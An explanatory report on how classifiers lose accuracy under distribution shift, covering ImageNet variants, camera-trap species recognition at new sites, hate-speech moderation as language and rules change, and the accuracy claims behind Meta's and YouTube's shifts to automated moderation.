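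Some earlier studies gave models only a few options per picture. Kisel and colleagues found that this made the task much easier, and that replacing random wrong options with similar-looking categories lowered scores by 10 to 15 points. That is as large as the whole drop on ImageNetV2, so measurements of a multimodal model's loss on new pictures are reliable only if researchers ask for its answers in exactly the same way on both sets.

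Even on corrected labels, GPT-4o scored 82.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 77.6%, well below the 92% to 97% that the five people in Shankar and colleagues' study reached on old ImageNet photographs. This suggests that trained people were still ahead of these models even without a shift, but the comparison is rough because the studies used different labels and partly different categories, and the people had prepared for weeks. Kisel and colleagues compared models with one another, so we can't tell from their results whether people would lose less accuracy on new pictures.

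In a small example from Guo's study, two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether the labels of photographs were wrong. Guo counted a label as wrong only if both models flagged it. Before using the models, Guo required that they find at least half of the wrong labels and that at least 80% of their flags be correct. They passed on difficult ImageNet photographs, where they found 68% of the wrong labels and 86% of their flags were correct. On ImageNet-A, they found only one of the 14 labels (7%) that the human annotator considered wrong.

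Fourteen labels from one annotator are too few for a precise estimate, and either model alone might have found more. But Guo had checked the models on photographs from the same family of tests, and the result didn't carry over. Current models can do many things GPT-4o could not, but a good result on one set of pictures can still mislead us about another.

### Animals at new camera sites

Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. One project can produce millions of pictures, so a classifier that sorts them as well as people do would save a lot of work. But each camera's background hardly changes from picture to picture, so a classifier can easily use it as a shortcut, like the grass behind the cows.

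Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images*, used 3.2 million pictures from Snapshot Serengeti, a project with 225 cameras in Tanzania. Experts judged that teams of volunteers had identified the species correctly 96.6% of the time. A combination of nine networks was correct 94.9% of the time. The researchers then let the networks answer only when their confidence was at least 43%. The networks matched the volunteers' accuracy on the pictures they answered, and 2.8% of the animal pictures were left to people.

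Norouzzadeh and colleagues concluded that their system could process 99.3% of all pictures as accurately as volunteers, saving more than 17,000 hours of work. But three quarters of the pictures contained no animal, and there were no expert labels to show how well volunteers recognised empty pictures. The researchers assumed that the volunteers' accuracy was again 96.6%, and most of the 99.3% depends on that assumption. They also seem to have used the expert-labelled test set to pick the best saved version of each network, which may have raised the scores slightly.

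All pictures from one triggering of a camera were kept together, in either the training data or the test data, so that near-copies wouldn't appear in both. But pictures from the same camera could still appear in both, so the test gives little evidence of how accurate a classifier would be on pictures from a camera in a new place.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much accuracy classifiers lose on pictures from new cameras. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained classifiers on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even days, then tested them on the same cameras' pictures from odd days and on pictures from nine cameras the classifiers had never seen. The region and the species were the same, and the overall mix of animals was similar.

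| Share of animals misclassified | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping away most of the background cut the errors by more than half at both groups of cameras. But the error rate was still more than twice as high at new cameras as at familiar ones, so the background can't explain the whole gap. Light, camera angle and distance also differ between sites. Beery and colleagues split the pictures by alternating days because splitting them at a single date made the test harder, as plants and animals changed with the seasons. The classifiers would therefore have done worse later in the year even at familiar cameras. The researchers had no human score to compare with the classifiers' loss.

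Researchers made this comparison into a standard test. The version of iWildCam in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for real-world shifts, trains classifiers on pictures from some cameras and tests them on pictures from others. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) also changes the region and some of the species between training and testing. A classifier can't name a species that is missing from its categories. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, therefore suggest using a detector to find animals of any species, then a classifier trained on a small number of local pictures to identify them.

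Later papers also report large drops in accuracy. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a classifier for Canadian parks that scored 95.6% at the sites where it was trained and 68.7% at new ones. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a milder case: a classifier trained in the United States scored 81.8% on Canadian pictures of the same species. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) concludes that developers should test at unseen sites before anyone relies on a classifier in the field.

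A newer kind of model can recognise animals at a site without any training there. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, BioCLIP 2, which can name more than 800,000 species, on pictures from 546 cameras. They gave it the names of the species to expect at each camera. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras, but between 50% and 80% at another 162. These figures give each species equal weight, so errors on a few rare species can lower a camera's score even if the model gets most pictures right. The test also used only pictures in which a detector had found an animal with high confidence, so unfiltered pictures might be harder.

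Jeon and colleagues also tried training the model at each site. They divided the pictures into periods of at least 30 days, trained on everything up to the end of one period, and tested on the next. At 20 cameras with detailed results, ordinary training lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%. The trained model did worse than the original at every camera, and at one, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. Many species had appeared only a few times, or not at all, before the next period began, and the backgrounds and animals kept changing.

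A more careful method changed fewer of the model's values and corrected for some species being rare. It raised the average to 82.2%, though the original model was still better at five of the 20 cameras. New local data can help, but a model that scores well on one month's pictures from a camera may not score well on the next month's.

### Old scores often still rank classifiers correctly

A classifier may lose many points on new pictures and still be the best one available. In the ImageNetV2 experiment, the classifiers' ranking hardly changed. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between accuracy on the old test and on new pictures for several kinds of pictures, including satellite images and iWildCam's animals. The correlations held across different network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. An ecologist choosing between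 two classifiers can therefore often use the old test, even if neither will score as well on pictures from a new camera.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a pattern can arise, which they don't claim is the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill s, and each picture has a difficulty. Difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty through the normal curve Φ, the classifier's accuracy is

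accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ to each accuracy puts it on a different scale. If the new pictures are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, every classifier's score on this scale falls by the same amount. A fall of 0.35 for every classifier reproduces the ImageNetV2 results quite well, even though the classifiers differ greatly in quality.

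| Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy, measured | New accuracy, from a fall of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial distortions and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that classifiers with higher scores on old data sometimes did worse on new data. This happened on Camelyon17 and on four of five other collections, among networks that differed only in random seed and length of training. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show one way this can happen. If some training labels are wrong and the data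 contain many irrelevant features, a classifier can use those features to fit the wrong labels, which lowers its accuracy more on new data than on old.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a possible warning sign that classifiers' accuracy on old pictures predicts their accuracy on new ones poorly. In such cases, how often pairs of classifiers agree on the old pictures also tends to be a poor predictor of how often they agree on the new ones. Developers can check agreement without labels for the new pictures.

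Even where the line holds for classifiers, it may not hold for people. Person B's score fell from 94.7% on the old photographs to 93.9% on the new ones. It would have fallen to about 90% if the new photographs had been as much harder for B as they were for the classifiers. FixRes was clearly better than Person A on the old photographs, but A was slightly ahead on the new ones, by a margin small enough to be luck. FixRes and Person B were too close to separate on the old photographs, but B was ahead by 4.3 points on the new ones. Luck would produce a lead that large only about twice in 10,000 tests.

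## How well do moderation classifiers keep up with changing language and rules?

Moderating posts is a less stable task than labeling photographs of dogs, for which the correct label hardly ever changes. People discuss new subjects and give old words new meanings, and some word their posts to get past moderators. The company can also change what it forbids.

### Why posts and their labels change

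Some of the change comes from the news. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied reader comments sent to a large German newspaper. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in January and February 2020, and 3,019 times in the next two months. A classifier trained on comments from 2019 had no examples of abuse about lockdowns or of comments blaming a group of people for the virus. The rules hadn't changed, so this was mostly covariate shift.

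Words can also change meaning. "Gammon", a word for ham, became a political insult as well, an example that *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier research. Such words typically keep their harmless meaning too, according to *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026), a dictionary of 19 of them. "Snowflake" is still a word about weather, so a classifier will make mistakes if it always flags the word or always ignores it.

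Users also adapt to enforcement. Franzese and colleagues note that people who want to post abuse routinely replace the words that filters catch with ordinary ones. In the first invented test, the classifier caught 900 of 1,000 violating posts. If half of the people behind those 900 posts try again in words the classifier misses, it will have caught 900 of 1,450 violating posts, and its recall will have dropped from 90% to 62%. Unlike people whose vocabulary changes because of a pandemic, these users are looking for the classifier's weaknesses. Reviewers who understand the new wording would still catch about as many posts as before.

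Finally, the rules can change. Justen and colleagues mention new laws on hate speech and managers who decide to restrict fewer comments. Suppose the company bans a slogan that appears in 200 of the 10,000 test posts. Under the old rules these posts were harmless, and both the classifier and the reviewer left them alone. The reviewer reads the new rule and catches 170 of them, but the classifier still leaves all 200 alone.

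| | Classifier | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the change | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| Accuracy under the new rule | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| Recall under the new rule | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy if the company keeps the old labels | 94.5% | 91.4% |

The reviewer is now slightly ahead of the classifier. But if nobody relabels the 200 posts, the classifier's lead will appear to grow from 1.4 to 3.1 points, because the old labels count the reviewer's correct answers as mistakes. Retraining the classifier on those labels would only teach it the old rule again.

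### Training on old posts and testing on newer ones

Most studies of hate speech report the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of violating posts caught, FP the number of harmless posts wrongly flagged, and FN the number of violating posts missed. The classifier in the first invented test has an F1 of 0.77. Harmless posts that a classifier doesn't flag don't affect F1, so a program that never flags anything gets 0. Many researchers also calculate F1 for the harmless category and average the two to get the macro-F1.

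An ordinary test divides posts at random, so the classifier trains on posts from the same weeks as the test posts. A company using a classifier doesn't have that advantage, because it can't train on next month's posts. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared random splits with chronological ones, which train on the earliest 70% of the posts and test on the last 15%. The share of abusive posts was kept the same in both, so a change in prevalence can't explain the results. The table gives the macro-F1 of RoBERTa, BERT's successor, for the English tweets and of BERT for the other data.

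| Posts | Period | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets (sexism and racism) | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 |
| Italian tweets (hate speech) | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 |
| Chinese posts (sexism) | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 |
| Spanish tweets (hate speech) | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 |
| English tweets (abuse in general) | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 |

Both large drops are in collections that cover more than two years, but the score hardly changed on the Chinese posts, which cover eight. Jin and colleagues suggest this is because the collectors of those posts searched for general terms such as "feminism". The collectors of the first English set also searched for the hashtag of an Australian cooking show, and most of the abusive tweets in the later test data were about its contestants. The annotators knew the show, but the contestants' names were not in the classifiers'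 training data, and the classifiers often labeled insults against the contestants as harmless.

A version of RoBERTa already trained on 11 collections of hateful and toxic text caught 84.0% of the abusive tweets on the random split of these tweets but only 40.2% on the chronological split, although its precision rose from 82.6% to 88.0%. Removing names and other topical words from the tweets reduced the gap in macro-F1 from 12.9 points to 9.7, but only because the score fell more on the random split than on the chronological one, so it didn't make the classifier better at judging later tweets.

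The two splits have different test tweets, but the later ones don't appear to have been harder. OpenAssistant, a general language model not trained on this collection, scored higher on the later tweets (0.715) than on the random sample (0.643). More of the later tweets contained swear words, which may have made them easier.

Justen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing two classifiers on the same comments, from November 2019 to June 2020. They trained the first only on earlier comments and the second on the same number of comments from the whole period, about a third of them from the test months. The labels were decisions by the newspaper's professional moderators to accept or reject each comment. The first classifier had an overall F1 of 0.590 and the second 0.632.

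| Month | Trained on the whole period | Trained on earlier comments only |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 |

Both classifiers got worse, but part of that decline may come from changes in the monthly share of rejected comments, which affects F1. The gap between their scores is better evidence of drift. It was one to five points until February and about eight to twelve from March, when the pandemic came to dominate the comments.

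Classifiers trained on later months, by contrast, did almost as well on earlier comments, probably because people keep mentioning old stories. All these classifiers relied on counts of common words and word pairs, so they couldn't use words that were missing from the training comments. Newer language models were trained on far more text and may handle an event like this better.

### When the score falls because hate gets rarer

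Justen and colleagues also cite a study of Italian tweets about immigrants, in which a version of BERT lost 0.227 points of F1 within six months. The drop can be explained by a fall in the share of tweets labelled hateful, from 32.5% in the first month to 8.6% in the last, rather than by very fast drift. A smaller share of hateful tweets lowers precision even if the classifier's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Had they done so, F1 would have fallen from 0.56 to about 0.32, close to the measured 0.33. Both rates actually rose, but the effects on F1 roughly cancelled out.

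The same problem affects a more recent study. Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked 20 models to judge Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, from a collection made in Singapore. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Most of the other models also got worse at detecting hate. The researchers argue that the models rely too much on older word associations and fail to recognise newer ones.

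They don't give the share of hateful posts in each year, but one can work it out from the results. FLAN-T5-small, a small Google model, never caught a hateful post. If it labelled everything as harmless, its recall on harmless posts was 1 and its precision was q, the share of posts that really were harmless. Its F1 on harmless posts would then be

F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

This score was 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022, so q rose from about 50% to 71% and the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. These shares and GPT-4o's two published F1 scores for each year are enough to calculate its recall and false-positive rate.

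| | 2017 | 2022, if only prevalence had changed | 2022, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 50% | 29% | 29% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| F1 on harmless posts | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The change in prevalence alone accounts for about four fifths of the fall. GPT-4o caught about the same share of hateful posts in 2022 as in 2017, so a failure to recognise new forms of hate doesn't explain the fall. It did flag somewhat more harmless posts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues use the example of mT0-large, a multilingual model whose F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38. By the same calculation, its F1 would have fallen to 0.38 even if its error rates had not changed.

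This doesn't prove that the models kept up. The published scores for 2017 are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts, which makes GPT-4o's recall for that year uncertain by around ten percentage points either way. A real decline of several points could go unnoticed.

### Do fixed tests pick the right model?

HateCheck, a test from 2021, was designed to find weaknesses that an average score hides. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, describe it as a set of texts constructed to test 29 abilities, with about 3,700 texts in their version. For example, a classifier should recognise threats but not flag a post that quotes hate speech to condemn it. The best models now get nearly everything right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol has a macro-F1 of 0.976, though the texts may have been in its training data.

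A high score on HateCheck doesn't guarantee a high score on ordinary posts. One version of RoBERTa, trained on several rounds of examples that people had written to fool classifiers, scored 0.95 on HateCheck, the highest of the 20 models in *Hatevolution*. On the dated Reddit posts it scored 0.59 and came ninth. GPT-4o came first on the Reddit posts but fifth on HateCheck, with 0.74.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked all 20 models on HateCheck and three other fixed tests, then compared these rankings with those on the Reddit posts and on sentences with newly coined words. Seven of the eight correlations are negative, ranging from −0.31 to −0.07, and the eighth is 0.19. They conclude that fixed tests are an unreliable guide as language changes. But the 90% interval for every correlation includes zero, so the results can't show that models with better scores on fixed tests do worse on changing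 language. At most, they show no clear relationship.

Even that is doubtful, because the correlations don't seem to match the scores in the paper. The five models with the lowest scores on HateCheck are all among the seven lowest on the Reddit posts, which would be odd if the two rankings were unrelated. The usual formula for a rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For HateCheck and the Reddit posts, the published scores give Σd² = 396, so ρ = 1 − 2,376/7,980, or about 0.70. The reported figure is −0.27. Recalculated in this way, all eight correlations are positive, from about 0.57 to 0.75. The fixed tests thus separated weak models from strong ones fairly well, much as old ImageNet scores do, but they were less good at finding the best model.

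Commercial services have the kinds of weaknesses HateCheck tests for. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five widely used moderation services. All five missed too much hate in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. They also flagged too many posts that argued against hate or reclaimed a slur. They often treated words for groups, such as "black", as signs of hate.

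OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. But in *Hatevolution*, OpenAI's service caught almost no hateful Reddit posts, with an F1 never above 0.13. The two studies used different posts and may have used different thresholds. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

Moving a classifier to another collection of posts can lower its score more than any of the time gaps above. Paschalides and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each of three collections, and it scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on held-out texts from the collection it was trained on. After training on MHS, a set of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, it scored only 0.43 on Dynamic, a set of texts written to fool classifiers. On HateCheck it scored 0.27, about 54 points lower than on held-out MHS texts. A program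 that never flagged anything would get 0.24. A classifier can also do well on a new collection. After training on Dynamic, DistilBERT scored 0.85 on HateCheck, which also consists of texts that people wrote to test classifiers.

Paschalides and colleagues warn that the collections differ in their definitions of hate, their sources and their annotators, so one can't tell which difference caused a loss. Dynamic's definition excludes attacks on somebody solely for being a man, while MHS's covers hostility based on any innate characteristic. A classifier trained on MHS could therefore flag such an attack correctly under MHS's rules and lose points for it on Dynamic. Some of the 54 points might also come from a difference between two sets of rules, though nobody knows how many.

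### Models that read the policy

A classifier trained on labelled posts needs new labels when the rules change. In the slogan example, the company would have to find posts with the slogan, relabel them and retrain the classifier. If it instead gave a language model the written policy along with each post, it would only need to add a sentence to the policy. This could save weeks of work and let the company apply different rules in different countries with the same model.

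Paschalides and colleagues tested ten models that had received no special training on the collections. Some, such as TypeSafe's Jev, choose between fixed answers according to written criteria. Another, CoPE, was trained to apply whatever policy it is given. The table compares the models' macro-F1 scores, with each collection's definition of hate speech in the instructions, to those of DistilBERT, which was trained on labels from the same collection.

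| | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Jev | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| DistilBERT, trained on the collection | 0.80 | 0.80–0.82 | 0.80–0.82 | – |

All three models beat the trained classifier on Dynamic and did very well on HateCheck. They did worse than DistilBERT on MHS and HateXplain, which contain real social media posts and comments. A company without labels under its own policy might still prefer such a model to a classifier trained on someone else's labels.

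These scores don't show whether the models follow the written definition or just know roughly what people mean by hate speech. To find out, Paschalides and colleagues ran seven of the models, including CoPE but not GPT-6 Sol, with and without the definition. In the 28 comparisons, the definition clearly improved agreement with the labels eight times and clearly reduced it eight times. It reduced CoPE's agreement on three of the four collections.

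The models did respond to the definition, which changed up to 28% of a model's answers. With one small open model on Dynamic, it corrected 7% of the answers and introduced errors in 14%. Splitting the definition into separate questions, such as whether a post targets a group and whether it is abusive, did not reliably help either. Outside HateCheck, this clearly improved the score in six of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. In the worst case, on HateCheck, a model went from catching 76% of hateful texts to catching 17%. A post counted as hateful only if the model answered yes to both questions, so one wrong answer was enough to miss a hateful post.

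However, agreement with labels is an imperfect measure of how well a model follows a policy. The annotators may not have followed their own definition closely, and HateXplain does not record its definition in full, so Paschalides and colleagues borrowed one from an earlier study. A model that applied the written definition exactly could therefore score lower for doing so. A more informative test would be to have people label the same posts under two different policies and check whether the model changes the right answers. In the slogan example, a model that can follow a new rule should change its answer on the 200 posts with the slogan and on hardly any others.

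A model that follows every rule may still not understand new words, because a policy against insults doesn't define "gammon". In *Hatevolution*, three annotators labelled 341 sentences, each paired with a version in which a recent word replaced an older one without changing the meaning. GPT-4o labelled the two versions differently in 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. Google's Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity, did so in only 2.9% and also had the best F1. OpenAI's moderation service gave every sentence the same label, so its rate of 0% doesn't show whether it understood the new words.

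### Do human reviewers drift too?

People have some advantages over classifiers when language changes. They follow the news, ask colleagues about unfamiliar expressions, and can apply a new rule on the day they read it. The annotators who knew the cooking show did not need a thousand labelled examples to recognise an insult against a contestant. But reviewers can miss new slang, and may gradually become stricter or more lenient without noticing.

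The Italian study hints at such drift. The same group of raters labelled all six months of tweets, and the share they marked as hateful fell from 32.5% to 8.6%. Its researchers suggested that the examples in the raters' instructions came from earlier years and may have been a poor guide to newer tweets, which could have made the labels inconsistent. Alternatively, people may have posted less hate. Distinguishing between these explanations would require having the raters relabel some of the first month's tweets in the last month. If the raters' judgments had changed, the labels would account for part of the fall in prevalence, and so for part of the classifier's apparent decline.

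The German newspaper data have a similar weakness, because the reference labels are whatever the moderators decided at the time. Suppose the rules stayed the same but the moderators became stricter during the pandemic and, out of every 100 comments, rejected three that they would have accepted a year earlier. A classifier that still accepted those comments would lose three percentage points of accuracy without having changed. If the newspaper retrained the classifier on the newer decisions, the classifier could regain those points by copying the moderators' new strictness.

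None of these studies had a second group of reviewers judge the same older and newer posts, as Shankar and colleagues did with photographs. People's scores stayed steady in that study, but this is weak evidence about moderators, because people can still recognize a cup in a new photograph, while a moderator who hasn't heard of a new insult may be as wrong about it as the classifier.

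## What happened when such classifiers were put to work?

Meta is now making the change that the company in the invented example was considering. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a test in which new large language models were better than both Meta's older software and its reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use such models in more of its moderation over the next few years. People would still write the rules and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

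Meta requires AI to beat its current methods consistently in all of its tests before the AI takes the lead in enforcement. Those methods include older software and contract workers, so an AI system could meet this requirement and still make more mistakes than the experienced reviewers Meta compares it with.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

In Meta's early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta has since cited smaller average gains. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a company statement that, on average, the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. If the average includes sexual solicitation, the gains elsewhere must have been smaller, and in some areas the systems may have done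 worse than people.

Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that these figures come from internal tests that nobody has independently verified. Infobae found no description of the method, the languages covered or what counted as an error. The definition of an error matters a great deal. In the first invented test, the reviewer caught 850 violating posts, so an AI system that finds 10% more catches 935. Its "mistakes" could be only the harmless posts it flags, or also the violating posts it misses.

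| | Reviewer | AI, if only wrong flags count | AI, if all errors count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts caught | 850 | 935 | 935 |
| Violating posts missed | 150 | 65 | 65 |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 540 | 470 | 535 |
| All errors | 690 | 535 | 600 |

If all errors count, nearly the whole improvement comes from catching more violations. Users whose posts are harmless would hardly notice a difference.

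An average can also hide languages in which the AI does badly. Suppose that people make mistakes equally often in every language, and that 80% of the test posts are in languages in which the AI makes 25% fewer mistakes than people. If it makes 35% more mistakes in the other languages, the average change is

0.8 × (−25%) + 0.2 × 35% = −13%

which is the figure Meta cites. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but it hasn't published results for each language. Its condition that the AI must win "in all of our tests" would rule out my invented case only if Meta tests every language separately.

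The labels may also inflate the AI's score. Meta trained the models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a June 2026 Financial Times report. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that some of these decisions came from appeals. If similar reviewers also set the reference labels for the test, the AI could score well partly by repeating their habits, as some image classifiers did with ImageNet's desktop computers.

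It is also unclear which model Meta tested. The Financial Times reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta cited the same two percentages in June and November, and in November it attributed them to its latest tests. It may have tested Muse Spark and got the same result, or repeated an older one. If the figures come from tests of Gemini, they are weak evidence about Muse Spark, which could make different mistakes even with the same instructions.

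### How fast Meta replaced reviewers

The two summaries of the Financial Times report disagree about timing. The Decoder writes that language models replaced roughly half of all human review requests in 2025, while heise online writes only that they have already replaced half. Meta's publications fit the second version better. In December 2025 Meta wrote that it had been testing the advanced models, and in March 2026 that it was beginning to deploy them. Some reviews may have gone to language models earlier, since WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes Meta as saying in 2025 that such models were starting to outperform people in select policy areas. The safest reading is that the share had reached about half by June 2026.

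Both summaries report that Meta planned to raise the share to about 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. That is fast for a change that Meta had said in March would take "the next few years". Some employees told the newspaper that it was too fast to supervise properly and that Meta had too few measures of how well the models were doing. Meta rejected the criticism and denied that it was making the change to save money.

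### What the live figures show

Meta publishes one measure from live posts, the precision of its removals. In the third quarter of 2025, it was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. Precision held steady on Facebook and rose on Instagram while Meta was introducing the new systems. This is better evidence for Meta's position than the 13% figure, because it covers posts Meta actually removed.

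These figures don't settle the matter, because they combine decisions by people, older software and the new models, across all languages. Precision also doesn't count violations that stay up, so it can rise when a company removes only the most obvious ones. Even with precision over 90%, the number of mistakes is large. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025.

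Meta also credits language models with reducing nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, where its measured prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had said that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next report onwards, so the method may have changed over the same period. A change of method can shift measured prevalence by a similar amount. On Instagram, the figure for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed this apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

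Ordinary software bugs also cause wrong removals. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. Nobody would have predicted this by comparing a classifier with reviewers on a test set.

### Employees' accounts and counts of takedowns

On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who said that the AI systems often misunderstood context, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. They described "skeleton teams" of moderators. Accounts of the interviews differ on the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams had two thirds or half of their former staff, while Infobae writes half or a third. The employees also said that it had become harder for users to reach a person who could reverse a wrong decision.

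The employees are anonymous, so outsiders can't check what each of them could see. People who work on complaints also mostly see the cases that went wrong, and some of the employees may have feared for their jobs. But they have seen the systems at work, and their complaint about languages concerns results that Meta hasn't published. The employees' account and Meta's average could both be correct if the AI does better on simple posts and worse on those that depend on context.

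Their point about speed is also somewhat persuasive. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision will make just as many mistakes in total if it makes about 15% more decisions, since 0.87 × 1.15 is about 1.

Employees are less reliable sources on what caused particular mistakes. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the moderation system combines language models with older algorithms, and that even people inside Meta struggle to tell why it made a given decision. An employee may therefore know that a removal was wrong but not whether a language model caused it.

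Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025. Several outlets report that it recorded 657 in the first half of 2026, but Infobae reports that this figure covers all platforms and that 514 of the cases were on Meta's. Compared with the 2025 average of 105 per half-year, recorded takedowns on Meta's platforms rose about fivefold if 514 is right and about sixfold if 657 is.

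Either increase is striking, but the group counts only the cases it hears about. More people may have reported cases because the group had become better known, or because of elections. Some of the takedowns may have been correct, and Meta says most of the account removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules. A few hundred cases are also far too few to estimate an error rate for platforms where Meta itself counts tens of millions of mistakes in a quarter. The count is more useful as a list of cases to investigate. Of these, 296 had been appealed, and the group could document a response in only 98.

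Meta could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its tests. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked it to do so within days of the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the possible benefits, such as fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. But they urged Meta to publish how the models perform across different cultures and conflict zones, including the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

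### YouTube's removals in 2020

YouTube's software normally flagged videos, and people then decided about most of them. When the Covid-19 pandemic kept many reviewers at home in March 2020, YouTube let the software remove more videos without human review. It explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it had to choose between removing too little and removing too much, and chose the second. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy to catch more violations.

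YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, compared with 6.1 million in the previous quarter. Users appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, but the success rate of those appeals rose from 25% to 50%. In September, the Financial Times reported that YouTube was giving more of the work back to human moderators.

The 50% is probably higher than the share of all removals that were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. YouTube reinstated about 160,000 videos, or 1.4% of those it removed. The share it wrongly removed is probably higher than that, because many people whose videos were wrongly removed won't have appealed. If only one in ten of them did, YouTube wrongly removed about 1.6 million videos, or 14%.

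The rise from 25% to 50% is still good evidence that removals became less accurate, unless users also became choosier about when to appeal. But it doesn't show that the software got worse or that an earlier test had been misleading, because YouTube had started using the software for a different task. When a classifier picks out videos for people to check, many false alarms are tolerable because the reviewers will catch most of them, but without reviewers each false alarm becomes a wrongful removal.

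### Facebook's 97% and its 5%

In 2021, Facebook regularly reported a "proactive rate" of about 97% for hate speech, meaning that it had found about 97% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it. But *Facebook Says AI Will Clean Up the Platform* (Seetharaman, Horwitz and Scheck, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reported that a team at Facebook had estimated in March 2021 that automated systems were removing posts that accounted for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech. For violence and incitement, the estimate was 0.6%.

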